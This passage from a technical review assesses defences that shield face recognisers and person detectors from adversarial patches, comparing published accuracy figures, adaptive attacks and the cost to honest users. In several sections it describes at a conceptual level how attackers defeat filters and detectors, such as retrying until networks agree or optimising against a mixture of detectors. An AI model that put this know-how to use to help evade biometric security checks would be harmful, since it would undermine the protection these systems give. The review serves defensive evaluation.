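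Cell size matters too. Liu and colleagues found that large cells cover too much of the face and small ones leave too much of the patch visible. They used an 8 by 8 grid and advise adjusting the number of cells in practice, which makes it harder to know how well the result would carry over to other patches and cameras.

### How much the 82.85% proves

With the grid, giving the attacker full knowledge of RADAP lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points for every patch shape in the table. Split-and-fill may be that hard to defeat, since the attacker has to fool the segmenter almost completely in each cell. But the figures would be much the same if the attack had failed to optimise through the grid.

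RADAP makes two yes-or-no decisions, first whether to flag each pixel and then whether to cover each cell. Liu and colleagues describe a smooth substitute for the first decision, a curve that rises from 0 to 1, but they don't explain how their attack handled the second. They acknowledge that RADAP without the grid suffers from blocked gradients, and they present split-and-fill as a way to reduce the problem. But counting the flagged pixels in a cell and comparing the total with a fixed limit adds another step with no useful gradient. If the attack had no good substitute for that step, the gradients may have provided little information about how to keep a cell uncovered.

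Other figures in the table suggest that the adaptive attack was weaker than it could have been. On irregular blobs, Segment and Complete scored 26.29% against the adaptive attack and 21.83% against the ordinary one, although an attacker who knows more should not do worse. The blobs are random, so some of the difference could be chance if the researchers generated new ones for each test, but the simplest explanation is that the adaptive attack missed some of the patches that the ordinary one found.

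The attack on Local Gradients Smoothing was probably too weak as well. Liu and colleagues treated the filter as if it left the picture unchanged, whereas Chiang and colleagues had defeated it by using the smoothing formula. The 18.09% for this filter may therefore be too high.

The attack ran for only 100 steps, although the patches used to train RADAP's segmenter came from attacks of up to 1,000 steps. Fooling two networks at once is harder than fooling one and may well take more steps.

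The 0.3 limit on colour changes also applied here. Without it, an adaptive attacker could use larger changes where they help and smaller ones elsewhere, so the strongest possible attack could only get stronger.

The test also covered only evasion, against one recogniser, MobileFaceNet, in a closed-set system. RADAP's results for impersonation and for open-set systems, the kind that most doors and gates use, come from tests with attackers who did not know about the defence.

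A more convincing test would run much longer, lift the limit on colours and try several substitutes for both decisions. It would also include attacks that use only the system's answers and so need no gradients. Until RADAP has passed such a test, 82.85% is best read as an upper limit on its accuracy. The grid probably accounts for some of the improvement over 16.45%, because it makes the segmenter's partial mistakes less useful to the attacker, but the published figures can't show how much.

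### A wider test of filters that protect object detectors

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences on the task of finding people in photographs. They made 94 types of patch with 13 attack methods and applied them to 94,000 images. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there.

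Patches made without regard to the defence reduced the average score to 30.74. Local Gradients Smoothing raised it to 71.58, Segment and Complete to 60.88, Jedi to 58.85 and DIFFender to 56.23. NutNet, another filter built on a generative network, had the best average at 76.53, followed by PAD at 76.12. PAD uses SAM, a large segmentation network, to look for areas that don't belong with their surroundings.

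Zheng and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks. Segment and Complete failed easily, and so did Local Gradients Smoothing once the attacker favoured smooth patterns. DIFFender degraded less than NutNet, and PAD was largely unaffected.

They attribute PAD's resistance partly to the complexity of SAM, which makes gradients hard to use, and DIFFender's to the randomness of its diffusion model. Both explanations are reasons for caution, because an attacker may find a better substitute for SAM and can reduce the effect of randomness by averaging many runs, though this takes more computing time. The result for PAD therefore has the same weakness as RADAP's.

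PAD would also be impractical at a gate. It took about 30 seconds per image, and in tests with printed patches it sometimes misclassified people as patches and removed them from the image.

Their explanation for Jedi is more encouraging. Jedi looks for unpredictable pixel values, and another filter, Zmask, looks for unusually strong activity inside the network. An attacker can suppress either sign, but according to Zheng and colleagues this also weakens the patch. A filter could therefore survive an informed attacker if it detects a feature that a patch needs in order to work. But neither filter did particularly well against ordinary patches. Jedi averaged 58.85, almost 13 points below Local Gradients Smoothing, so its advantage is that its score has less room to fall when the attacker adapts.

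As with DisPatch, success at helping a detector find people doesn't show that a filter leaves their faces fit to identify.

### Patches with little for a filter to find

An attacker can sometimes defeat a filter without knowing which one is in use. Most filters detect conspicuous patterns, so a patch that blends into the picture may evade several of them.

Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of natural-looking patch made with generative models. Against one of them, the detector scored 73.48 without a defence, 73.47 with Segment and Complete, 67.51 with DIFFender and 83.15 with PAD. Against one of the noisier attacks, it scored 36.57 without a defence, and all three filters raised that score by at least 11 points. The natural-looking patches were harder to remove but did much less harm when there was no defence.

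Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine, high-contrast detail between natural-looking and noisy patches, although researchers had generally assumed that natural-looking patches escape filters because they contain less of it. They argue that filters miss these patches because they differ statistically from the ones the filters were built to recognise. They reduced this problem by retraining Segment and Complete on a wider variety of patches, which raised its score from 70.03 to 76.86 with one natural-looking type and from 68.50 to 76.48 with the other.

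Retraining helped unevenly against patches outside the new training set. On one such type, it raised Segment and Complete's score from 4.17 to 71.29, but raised that of another filter, Adyolo, only from 18.29 to 22.36. RADAP's segmenter learned from patches of many shapes, but a single attack method produced all their patterns, so it may have a similar weakness against patterns from other methods.

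*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) made patches that people could hardly see. It finds a part of the image that matters to the classifier but where the human eye is less sensitive to changes, then alters the brightness of the pixels there while keeping their basic colour. When 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean and attacked images, they picked out the attacked one only 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a method that only limited the size of each change.

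Dutta and Zhang tested six filters on photographs of objects. The attacker knew the classifier and computed a patch to make it label each image a toaster, but did not account for any filter. The figures are the percentages of attacks that still succeeded after filtering. The conspicuous patch of Brown and colleagues is included for comparison.

| Filter | Conspicuous patch | Low-visibility patch |
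|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Segment and Complete | 2.7% | 100% |
| Digital Watermarking | 1.4% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 98.6% |

Digital Watermarking failed because the point that most influenced the result was outside the patch in about 70% of the low-visibility attacks. Jedi did best, which fits the idea that it is hard to make a patch predictable, but nearly four in five attacks still got past it.

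The attack had some advantages that a person at a gate would lack. Its patch covered 14% of the image, more than twice the share that eyeglass frames cover, and smaller patches worked less well. It was also fitted to one photograph, whereas the look of a wearer's skin changes with the lighting and angle. Dutta and Zhang also used the method on faces, where it impersonated three chosen people in 94.5% to 99.4% of attempts, depending on the recogniser. Those recognisers had no filter, so the results show that low-visibility patches can fool a face recogniser, but not how well a filter trained on faces would find them.

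*Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin, 2026) describes another way to make a patch on a face less noticeable. The researchers computed adversarial noise, refined it with a diffusion model, blurred it and blended it into photographs of celebrities. The patched images had a structural similarity of 0.94 to the originals, where 1 means identical. They also propose a detector, but it needs a clean copy of the same photograph for comparison. An investigator might have that copy, but a camera at a gate has only the picture it has just taken, so the detector could not replace a filter there.

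### The argument from secrecy

Supporters of filters can reply that real attackers have to print their patches and rarely know what is inside a system. If so, tests against unaware attackers may reflect real conditions better than adaptive tests do.

In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues report on a competition in which systems had to detect attacked face images or recognise people despite the attacks. None of the attacks used worn patches. The organisers did not know the teams' systems, so they computed the optimised attacks on ArcFace instead, and they gave every team the same fixed set of test images. The detectors therefore never faced an attacker who adapted to them.

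The best detector overall missed 0.19% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean ones. A version that missed slightly fewer attacks, 0.16%, wrongly flagged 16.98% of clean images. All the detectors had the most trouble with a grid of black lines drawn across the face. The teams had not seen this pattern in training, and making it requires no knowledge of any recogniser and hardly any computing.

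The winning recognition system blurred each photograph before passing it to FaceNet. Against one attack that spread noise across the image, only 6.10% of impersonation attempts and 14.00% of evasion attempts succeeded. But evasion succeeded in 40.63% of attempts with an attack that placed its noise in small areas, the closest in the competition to an adversarial patch, and in 71.09% with the black grid.

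The blur also may not be the only reason for the win, because the winner started with a much better recogniser. On clean images, the winner's equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where wrongful acceptances and rejections are equally common) was 4.11%, compared with 12.90% for the runner-up. Tremoço and colleagues don't report how the winner performed without the blur.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about secrecy. The attacker knew the recogniser, ArcFace, but not how the system prepared the photograph. The study tested faint noise across the whole image, instead of patches, on 3,000 photographs of 300 people.

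The face detector greatly affected whether evasion succeeded, while the method used to shrink the picture had little effect. Each detector crops the face slightly differently, which shifts and rescales the noise before it reaches the recogniser. Evasion succeeded almost every time when the attacker and the system used the same detector. In the worst case for the attacker, a different detector reduced the success rate from 100% to 22%.

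Even a detector the attacker knows about could disrupt the attack, because the noise slightly moved the box the detector drew around the face. For one attack, this shift raised the similarity between the attacked image and the original from −0.58 to −0.30. A worn patch could also move the box, and its maker would have to allow for that.

However, most changes of detector gave much less protection. One attack computed for the MTCNN detector succeeded in 66% of cases when the system used OpenCV's detector, but in 94% to 99% with each of the five others. Croft and colleagues then computed the noise to work with a mixture of detectors and resizing methods, which raised the success rate to 90% against OpenCV's detector and 100% against the others. The attacker no longer needed to know which detector the system used, although the mixture was drawn from a list that included that detector. A privately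 developed detector might give better protection.

An attacker should be able to defeat filters without knowing the system's exact design. If they suspect that it uses JPEG, smoothing or a segmenter, they could look for a patch that works against all three. Such a patch would probably be weaker than one made for a known filter.

Having to print the patch is a more reliable obstacle for attackers. The adaptive attacks on RADAP and on the two early filters took place entirely on a computer, where every pixel reaches the filter as the attacker intended. A printed patch also has to work despite printing errors, changes in lighting and the wearer's movements. Printing should weaken low-visibility patches most, because it distorts the precise brightness changes they rely on. Still, Dutta and Zhang report that about 70% of their printed patches worked on objects seen from various angles.

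Zheng and colleagues tested printed patches and found that the attacks weakened with distance and that Local Gradients Smoothing and some other filters still worked. The patches had not been designed to defeat the filters, so the results support using a filter only against an attacker who ignores it. They don't show that having to print the patch would stop an attacker who designs it to defeat the filter.

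How long a filter stays secret also depends on where it is used. An attacker can buy a mass-market phone or door camera and practise against it. Leonenkova and colleagues often fooled a commercial camera even without knowing how it worked. A filter used at a single site is harder to study, and a guard may notice someone who keeps returning in different glasses.

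## Whether part-based checks survive an attacker who knows about them

A vote among facial regions helps only if a patch that fools one region usually leaves the others working. Suppose a patch fools each of five regions 20% of the time and must fool at least three to win the vote. If the regions fail independently, it wins only 5.8% of the time. If they always fail together, it wins 20% of the time, so the vote gives no protection.

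In real systems, the regions' failures are probably partly shared and partly independent. Suppose half of each region's failures come from a cause that affects all five regions at once, and the rest are independent. The patch then succeeds about 11% of the time, nearly twice the rate for fully independent regions. An attacker who knows about the defence will look for patterns that make several regions fail together, so tests with unaware attackers may make the regions seem more independent than they are.

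Researchers do not appear to have tested separate recognisers for parts of the face against adaptive patch attacks. The closest evidence comes from studies of why networks fail together, and from two detectors that check parts of the face or pieces of the photograph for attacks.

### What makes regions fail together

The best argument that part-based checks fail independently is a thought experiment in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). If two networks learn from separate parts of the input, a change computed to fool one should not fool the other. For example, a sticker on the forehead cannot affect a network that sees only the mouth.

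But an attacker with enough room can attack both networks at once. The same paper describes two models trained on specially altered images of handwritten digits. A change that fooled one did not fool the other, so fooling both meant combining the two changes. A patterned face mask has room for different patterns over the nose, mouth and chin.

Networks trained on similar data can also fail against the same attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that such networks learn the same brittle features, which help them find the right answer but are easy for an attacker to disrupt. An eye network and a mouth network are trained on different parts of the face, so they may share fewer of these features than two networks trained on the whole face.

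Using different networks isn't enough to stop an attack on one from fooling another. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on handwritten digits and found that attacks carried over just as easily between networks with very different internal values, because the networks had learned almost the same features in different forms. Training them to learn less similar features considerably reduced how often attacks carried over, with little loss of accuracy, but the benefit shrank as the attacks grew stronger. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that even a combination of unrelated detectors failed against an adaptive attacker, because images that fooled one often fooled the others.

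Networks that share layers are more likely to fail together. Wiedeman and Wang also built a network with two parallel paths, each of which reconstructed the input image. Each path had six layers, four of them shared with the other path. When they separated more of the layers, an attack was less likely to spoil both reconstructions. They counted a success if a classifier recognised either reconstruction, which is an easier standard than a majority vote.

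In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) divided faces into nine regions but trained only six networks, because matching regions on the left and right shared one. A pattern that fools the network on one eye might therefore fool it on the other when mirrored, and a pair of glasses could carry both patterns.

Every region also depends on the same steps to find and align the face, so a patch that disrupts those steps can make all the regions fail together. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* reports that alignment raised FaceNet's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two-thirds of its errors.

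### Fooling the detector and the recogniser together

Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, tested whether one patch could fool both a face detector and a whole-face recogniser. They digitally added patterned eyeglass frames to photographs of five people and gave the attacker full knowledge of the system.

Impersonation requires the detector to find the face and pass it to the recogniser. Large frames with a random pattern lowered the detector's average confidence from 0.78–0.93 to 0.47–0.55, and the detector no longer found the faces. Adversarial frames of the same size raised its confidence above its level on clean photographs. Impersonation succeeded in every attempt for four of the five people and in 67% of attempts for the fifth. Evasion succeeded for all five, whether the attacker wanted the detector to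 find the face or to miss it.

Patches designed to fool only the detector or only the recogniser fooled the other network less than half the time. This supports the argument that components with different designs and tasks, like these two, often fail separately against an unaware attacker. But these differences gave almost no protection once the attacker targeted both networks.

The study was small and used only digital patches. The detector also locates the landmarks used for alignment, but Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the patches changed where it placed them.

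### AmI and the neurons for eyes, nose and mouth

AmI, short for "Attacks meet Interpretability", is the detector that Tao and colleagues were promoting when they tested feature squeezing. It makes an altered copy of a whole-face network, VGG-Face, that relies more on the eyes, nose and mouth, but it does not recognise each part separately. If the copy and the original identify different people, the system treats the photograph as an attack. Tao and colleagues reasoned that a network recognises an ordinary photograph mainly by its facial features, whereas an attack works through neurons (single units in the network) that have little to do with those features.

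To find the neurons for the nose, AmI first replaces the nose in a photograph with other people's noses. It keeps the neurons whose activation changes by more than the median for their layer. It then copies the original nose onto other people's faces and keeps only the neurons that change by no more than the median. A neuron that passes both tests reacts to a different nose but not to a different face around the same nose. The method does the same for each eye and the mouth, using ten photographs. It found fewer than 20 neurons for any part in any layer, although the layers contained between 64 and 4,096 neurons.

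In one early layer, the left eye, right eye and nose were all linked to the same three neurons, so an attack on one part could affect the network's response to the others.

The altered copy weakens strongly active neurons that don't belong to any part and strengthens those that do. It multiplies the activation of each part neuron by

$$2.15-e^{-x/\beta}$$

where $x$ is how far the activation is above the minimum, measured in standard deviations, and $\beta$ is a setting that Tao and colleagues give as 60. If $x$ is 6, the copy multiplies the activation by about 1.25. With $\beta$ at 8, it would multiply the same activation by about 1.68, so a smaller setting strengthens these neurons more.

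Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 97% to 98% of patches and 85% of adversarial glasses, but none of the attackers accounted for AmI. It raised false alarms on 9.91% of ordinary photographs, less than half the rate for feature squeezing.

The facial parts contributed less to these results than the method's description suggests. AmI detected 94% to 97% of patches when it only weakened the neurons not tied to facial parts, but just 8% to 19% when it only strengthened the part neurons. It therefore caught patches mostly by suppressing the rest of the network, though the part neurons still determined which neurons to suppress.

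### The dispute over AmI

In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) concluded that AmI is not robust, after it detected 0% of his attacks. He used faint noise across the whole image, changing each colour value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and did not test patches.

Carlini computed the noise against the original network alone, then checked whether AmI's altered copy gave the same wrong name. If it didn't, he tried again with another randomly chosen name until the two networks' answers matched. This always worked, after a median of 25 attempts.

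The 0% describes the images left at the end of this process. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that each succeeded about 3% of the time and AmI stopped the other 97%. This is close to the 97% to 100% that Tao and colleagues reported for similar noise. The two results may be compatible, because Carlini's attacker could keep trying. Carlini expected that an attack designed for AmI would need much less work.

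*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) then reproduced the original results, but only by changing $\beta$ for different attacks. The two figures for patches and for glasses come from choosing different people to impersonate.

| Attack | Published detection rate | Rate with $\beta$ = 60 | $\beta$ that gave the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
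| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| Faint noise, one step | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Faint noise, many steps | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that tuning produced the published figures. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because an adjustable setting can often be made to match a chosen detection rate. They also found that AmI's results varied with the operating system and software, which might account for some of the gap between their results and the published ones. Either way, AmI did much worse at its stated setting in their tests, and an operator can't retune a detector for an attack before it happens.

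A rebuttal to Carlini's criticism of AmI used his code to generate new attacks. AmI detected none of them with $\beta$ at 60, confirming his result, but detected all of them with $\beta$ at 5.

This does not show that the retuned detector is robust. The attacks had worked because the original network and the copy with $\beta$ at 60 gave the same wrong name. Changing $\beta$ produced a copy that no longer agreed with the original on those images. An attacker using Carlini's method would test new images against the new copy until it agreed with the original again. Ma and colleagues did not test this attack.

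They also do not give the false alarm rate with $\beta$ at 5, which matters because a detector that rejected every photograph would also catch all of Carlini's attacks. Lowering $\beta$ changes the copy more, which may make its output differ from the original's on unaltered faces as well. Tao and colleagues had already found that strengthening too many neurons raised false alarms to between 20% and 31%.

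### Checking random pieces of the photograph

Xie, Luo and Lu (2023), in *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems*, propose a detector that they say withstands adaptive attacks. It divides each photograph into nine rectangles (the "random patches" of the title) using two vertical and two horizontal lines placed at random within set limits. It then enlarges the rectangles, and a network checks each one for signs of an attack. If the network flags any of them, the system rejects the photograph before recognition.

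This rule is stricter than a majority vote because the attacker has to get every rectangle past the network. Suppose patterned glasses appear in three rectangles, each with a 20% chance of going undetected. All three go undetected 0.8% of the time if the chances are independent, and 20% of the time if the three are always missed or caught together. Complete independence is unlikely because the same network checks all nine rectangles.

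Xie and colleagues tested digital hat and glasses attacks on photographs of 526 people. When the attackers did not know about the detector, every version of it, including one that examined the whole photograph at once, missed at most 0.19% of attacks. They then tested attackers who knew how the detector divided the photograph but had to practise on a different network, and attackers who had the actual network. The figures below are the percentages of attacks the detector missed, with ranges covering three network designs.

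| What the detector examines | Hats, method known | Glasses, method known | Hats, network known | Glasses, network known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 8.65–46.58 | 3.30–18.54 | 100 | 99.14 |
| Nine equal rectangles | 0.00 | 0.00–0.10 | 95.25 | 68.63 |
| Nine random rectangles | 0.00–3.80 | 0.00–0.57 | 59.13 | 36.50 |

Dividing the photograph helped a great deal when the attacker had to practise on a substitute network. When the attacker had the actual network, dividing the photograph along random lines helped, but more than half of the hats and over a third of the glasses still got past the defence. The defence therefore withstands some adaptive attackers, but does not reliably withstand those with full knowledge. Random lines could also help an attacker who can try again, because each new photograph is divided differently, which gives the attacker another chance to pass.

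The full-knowledge attack could also have been stronger. It had to balance fooling the recogniser against fooling the detector, and Xie and colleagues gave the second aim the lowest of the three weights they considered. When the attacker knew only the method, raising that weight a hundredfold increased the share of missed glasses from 0.57% to 9.13%. They did not repeat this test for the full-knowledge attack. Attackers could probably have prioritised avoiding detection more, because the adaptive hats fooled the recogniser almost as well as the ordinary ones, with an average similarity to the impersonation target of 0.447 compared with 0.457.

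The attack's published formula may also have weakened the attack, if it used the detector's training labels. In training, a rectangle containing 800 or more attacked pixels gets a label of about 1, and one containing 200 gets a label of 0.25. The formula pushes the detector's score towards one minus the label. For a label of 1, this pushes the score towards 0, which helps the attacker. For a label of 0.25, it pushes the score towards 0.75, which makes an alarm more likely.

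*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a related mistake in a test of another defence, which used a separate detector for each category. The attack wasted effort trying to raise the scores of all the wrong categories' detectors at once. An attack on a five-region vote could make the same mistake by trying to fool all five regions when three would be enough.

The random-rectangle detector wrongly rejected few ordinary photographs, at most 1.33% in the main tests and 3.75% in one test on a collection it had not trained on. However, it cannot identify the person wearing the patch, and doing so is the main promise of part-based recognition.

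### What a decisive test would need

Ozturk and colleagues built the closest candidate for such a test. In one of their designs, networks compare corresponding crops of two faces, and the system takes a weighted sum of the similarities. With nine crops, average accuracy over seven collections was 95.18%, against 95.09% for a network given the whole face. This weakens the objection that dividing a face discards too much information. The system did better than the whole-face network on one collection of frontal photographs but slightly worse on faces in varied poses.

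Ozturk and colleagues wanted to show which regions influence a decision, and they did not test adversarial patches. Their nine crops also overlap heavily, since each is 56 pixels wide in a 112-pixel image and a new one starts every 28 pixels. Glasses 80 pixels wide and 25 high, centred at about eye level, could cover part of every crop. In a version with 49 smaller crops, the glasses could cover part of 28, which is more than half. Even in a grid of 16 small crops with no overlap, they could cover part of eight, so a majority vote could fail. A better test would cut the face around its features, so that glasses affect the two eye regions and as little else as possible.

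Their other design, RRFNet, is slightly more accurate but less suitable. It runs one network on every crop and averages the resulting vectors before comparing faces. The published formula doesn't limit the length of each vector, so one corrupted crop can outweigh several clean ones. Suppose four clean crops each produce a vector of length 1 that points towards the wearer, while a patch makes the fifth produce one of length 10 that points towards an unrelated stranger. The average then has a similarity of 0.37 to the wearer and 0.93 to the stranger. Scoring each crop separately and limiting its score would prevent this.

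The test should assume an attacker who knows the whole system and designs one pattern to fool the detector, the alignment step and enough regions for the attack to succeed. ROCK's adaptive tests, in which Li and colleagues added faint noise to images, can't replace this test. Researchers who did not build the defence should run the attack, try different weights for its aims and continue until more computing time no longer improves it.

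The researchers should also run the test twice, once with crop positions taken from the clean photograph and once with positions found in the patched one. A large difference would show that the patch defeats the vote by moving the regions. If the vote fails even with the correct positions, they could compare how often each region fails alone with how often several fail together.

The test should include stickers, glasses and face masks because they cover different amounts of the face, and a five-region vote should tolerate one or two corrupted regions but not three. It should measure evasion and impersonation on people absent from training, at a fixed false acceptance rate, and compare the results with those of a whole-face recogniser trained on the same photographs. The researchers would then need to print the most successful patterns and photograph people wearing them, because small head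 movements could change which regions a patch reaches.

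## What covering part of a face costs honest users

Almost everyone who walks up to a camera is honest, so even a filter that stops attackers can do more harm than good if it often makes recognition fail for ordinary users. This can happen when the filter covers something harmless, such as a pair of glasses, and leaves the recogniser too little of the face to identify.

### Accuracy after perfect covering

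In one test of RADAP, Liu and colleagues gave the filter the exact location of each patch, so it covered the whole patch and nothing else. Any remaining loss of accuracy came from hiding that part of the face. They compared an ordinary recogniser with two trained on partly blanked-out faces. The figures are percentages of faces identified correctly in the 100-person test.

| Recogniser's training | Nothing covered | Eyeglasses | Sticker | Face mask | Irregular blobs |
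|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.43 | 64.23 | 82.96 | 61.95 | 55.32 |
| Rectangles blanked out | 92.97 | 88.70 | 90.83 | 83.08 | 71.93 |
| Irregular blobs blanked out | 94.09 | 91.42 | 92.56 | 87.46 | 78.90 |

The ordinary recogniser lost 25 percentage points when the filter covered eyeglass patches, even though none of the attacker's pattern remained. An honest user could suffer the same loss if the filter mistook ordinary glasses for a patch and covered them exactly, because the recogniser would receive the same picture as if the glasses had been adversarial.

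Eyeglass frames hide much less of a face than a mask does, yet covering them reduced the ordinary recogniser's performance almost as much. Training on irregular blobs cut the loss from 25 points to less than 3, so most of the original loss probably came from the recogniser's unfamiliarity with blank areas around the eyes. With face masks, the same training cut the loss from 27 points to just under 7, presumably because the lower half of the face contains information that the rest can't fully replace.

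RADAP did almost as well with its own segmenter as with the exact patch locations, so finding patches more precisely would barely help against an attacker who doesn't know about the filter.

Training on covered faces also raised accuracy on uncovered faces, from 89.43% to 94.09%. Operators who can retrain the recogniser have good reason to do so before adding a filter that covers patches. Those with a sealed commercial system should first find out how accurately it recognises faces with missing regions.

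### Which parts of the face a recogniser needs

Bunzel (2022), in *Robust face recognition*, identified three areas where someone could wear a patch inconspicuously: the eyes, the forehead, and the mouth and nose. He asked how much of a face a system needs for identification, and whether removing these areas could be a workable defence. Removing an area from every photograph would avoid the need to find the patch, but it would also remove that part of the face from honest users' photographs.

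Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, measured which areas of the face nine recognisers relied on, using photographs of 1,000 celebrities. They compared pairs of photographs of the same person and worked backwards through the network to find the pixels that contributed most to the match. The nose accounted for 18.9% to 29.7% of the most important areas. About half of the most important pixels were on the face but outside the eyes, nose, mouth and other labelled features.

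To check their method, the researchers blackened the 1% of pixels it ranked as most important. This lowered the average similarity by 0.115, compared with 0.029 for the same number of random pixels. Blackening 10% lowered it by 0.337, compared with 0.167 for random pixels. Photographs of the same person already had an average similarity below 0.5, so a loss that large could push many honest users below the threshold. However, a filter would normally cover less important pixels too.

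The important areas also varied from photograph to photograph. For one person, the nose made up between 4% and 44% of the most important pixels, so no single region is always safe to cover. For another, eyeglasses made up 15%, so covering or removing them could make recognition harder.

Technology Networks' *Half a Face is Enough for Recognition Software* reports that a system correctly identified people from the lower half of the face 60% of the time, and from the eyes and nose together 40% of the time. Training on partial faces raised both figures to about 90%. Even after this training, accuracy remained low for a single part, such as the nose, mouth or forehead, which is a problem for part-based recognition because it relies on such parts.

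### How well commercial systems recognise people in masks

The pandemic prompted much larger tests of recognition with part of the face hidden. In July 2020, NIST reported that even the best of 89 commercial algorithms built before the pandemic had error rates between 5% and 50% when matching faces with digitally added masks to unmasked photographs of the same people.

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 newer algorithms, for a total of 152. It used 6.2 million images, comparing photographs of travellers at the US border with photographs from immigration applications. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of travellers without masks and about 5% with the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face.

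Many other algorithms did much worse. Some that rejected fewer than 1% of unmasked travellers rejected 10% to 40% of masked ones. An operator therefore can't use a system's accuracy on uncovered faces to predict how well it will work when a filter covers part of the face.

Masks worn higher on the face led to more rejections. For the median newer algorithm, the rejection rate was about 6 times the unmasked rate when the mask sat below the nose, 20 times when it covered a typical amount of the nose and 30 times when it reached nearly to the eyes. This fits Borsukiewicz and colleagues' finding that recognisers rely heavily on the nose, although the higher masks also hid more of the face.

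Algorithms appear to have improved since then. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a vendor's account of NIST's results as of December 2023, gives the best algorithm's rejection rate as 0.60% with masks and 0.13% without. The stated false match rate was one in a million, stricter than in the 2020 test, and a stricter rate normally causes more rejections. The two tests' results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a good commercial system can now recognise most people from the upper face alone.

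That is encouraging for a filter that covers the mouth and nose, but less so for one that covers the eyes. Ngan and colleagues did not add glasses to the photographs, and they used only solid-colour masks. They note that patterned masks might cause more errors in locating the face.

### False alarms on ordinary faces

Filters affect different honest users depending on what they detect. Local Gradients Smoothing darkens areas with sharp contrast, so a beard, heavy eyeliner or a patterned scarf could trigger it. A segmenter trained on adversarial patterns should make fewer errors on beards and ordinary glasses, which are common in photographs of faces. But its training data may include few bandages, eye patches or large scars, so it could wrongly label them as adversarial patches.

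A part-based check may mistake a bandage on the nose for a small adversarial patch, because both lower one region's similarity to the photograph on file and leave the other regions unchanged. Heavy make-up could have the same effect around the eyes or mouth. Patterned clothing should matter less because most systems crop the picture to the face, although a scarf or high collar may remain in view.

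These effects are predictions based on how the defences work. The published false alarm rates for AmI and the other detectors are averages over ordinary photographs, so they don't show which people triggered the alarms.

RADAP's accuracy on clean photographs is indirect evidence of false alarms. With the ordinary recogniser, the segmenter alone left accuracy unchanged at 89.43%, but adding the grid lowered it to 88.62%. The grid covers only cells that contain flagged pixels, so the segmenter must have flagged parts of some faces that had no patch.

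The 0.81-point drop could result from different numbers of false covers, depending on how much harm each one did. False covers on about 3% of photographs would explain the drop if each did as much harm as covering eyeglass frames, but it would take about one photograph in eight if each did only as much harm as covering a sticker. When the recogniser was trained on irregular blobs, accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of 94.09%, so retraining made these mistakes almost harmless.

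The older filters led to more rejections of honest users than RADAP did. In the open-set test without an attack, the small ArcMob recogniser rejected 11.20% of genuine pairs with Local Gradients Smoothing and 8.20% with JPEG compression. With RADAP it rejected 1.80%, or 1.97% with the grid. Differences in how the recognisers were trained may explain part of this gap.

### Whether some groups are affected more

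A filter can have a low overall false alarm rate and still often flag honest users in a small group. Suppose 2% of users have a bandage, a large scar or another unusual feature, and the filter flags 30% of them but only 0.4% of everyone else. The overall false alarm rate is just under 1%, but people in the small group are 75 times as likely to be flagged as other users.

Hiding part of the face can also affect women more than men. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues blackened the most important 1% of pixels, average similarity fell by 0.125 for women and 0.104 for men. Women's similarity was also slightly lower to begin with (0.464 compared with 0.482), so with the same cover, a recogniser using a fixed threshold would probably reject more women than men. The researchers suggest that recognisers may be less accurate when make-up and hairstyle change, which could be more common in photographs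 of women.

Similarity also fell more for East Asian and white celebrities than for the other ethnic groups. Black pixels contrast more with lighter skin, so the colour of the cover may explain part of this difference.

Some users' similarity scores are close to the rejection threshold before a filter covers any of the face. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor photography can raise rejection rates for particular groups, for example when dim lighting underexposes people with dark skin or a fixed camera views very tall or short people at an angle. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and covering part of the face lowers similarity by 0.1. A well-lit user who started at 0.70 still passes with 0.60, but a poorly lit user who started at 0.45 drops to 0.35 and is rejected.

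Ngan and colleagues postponed comparing recognition of masked faces across demographic groups. A 2021 US Department of Homeland Security trial with 601 volunteers compared recognition across genders and skin tones, with and without masks, as described in Biometric Update's *DHS details 2022 biometrics rally focused on group face processing*. Repeating the trial with a patch filter running would show whether the filter raises more false alarms for some groups.

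### Why most alarms would be false

Even a seemingly low false alarm rate causes trouble when attacks are rare. Let $a$ be the share of attempts that are attacks, $q$ the false alarm rate and $d$ the share of attacks that the filter detects. The number of honest people stopped for each attacker caught is

$$\frac{q(1-a)}{ad}$$

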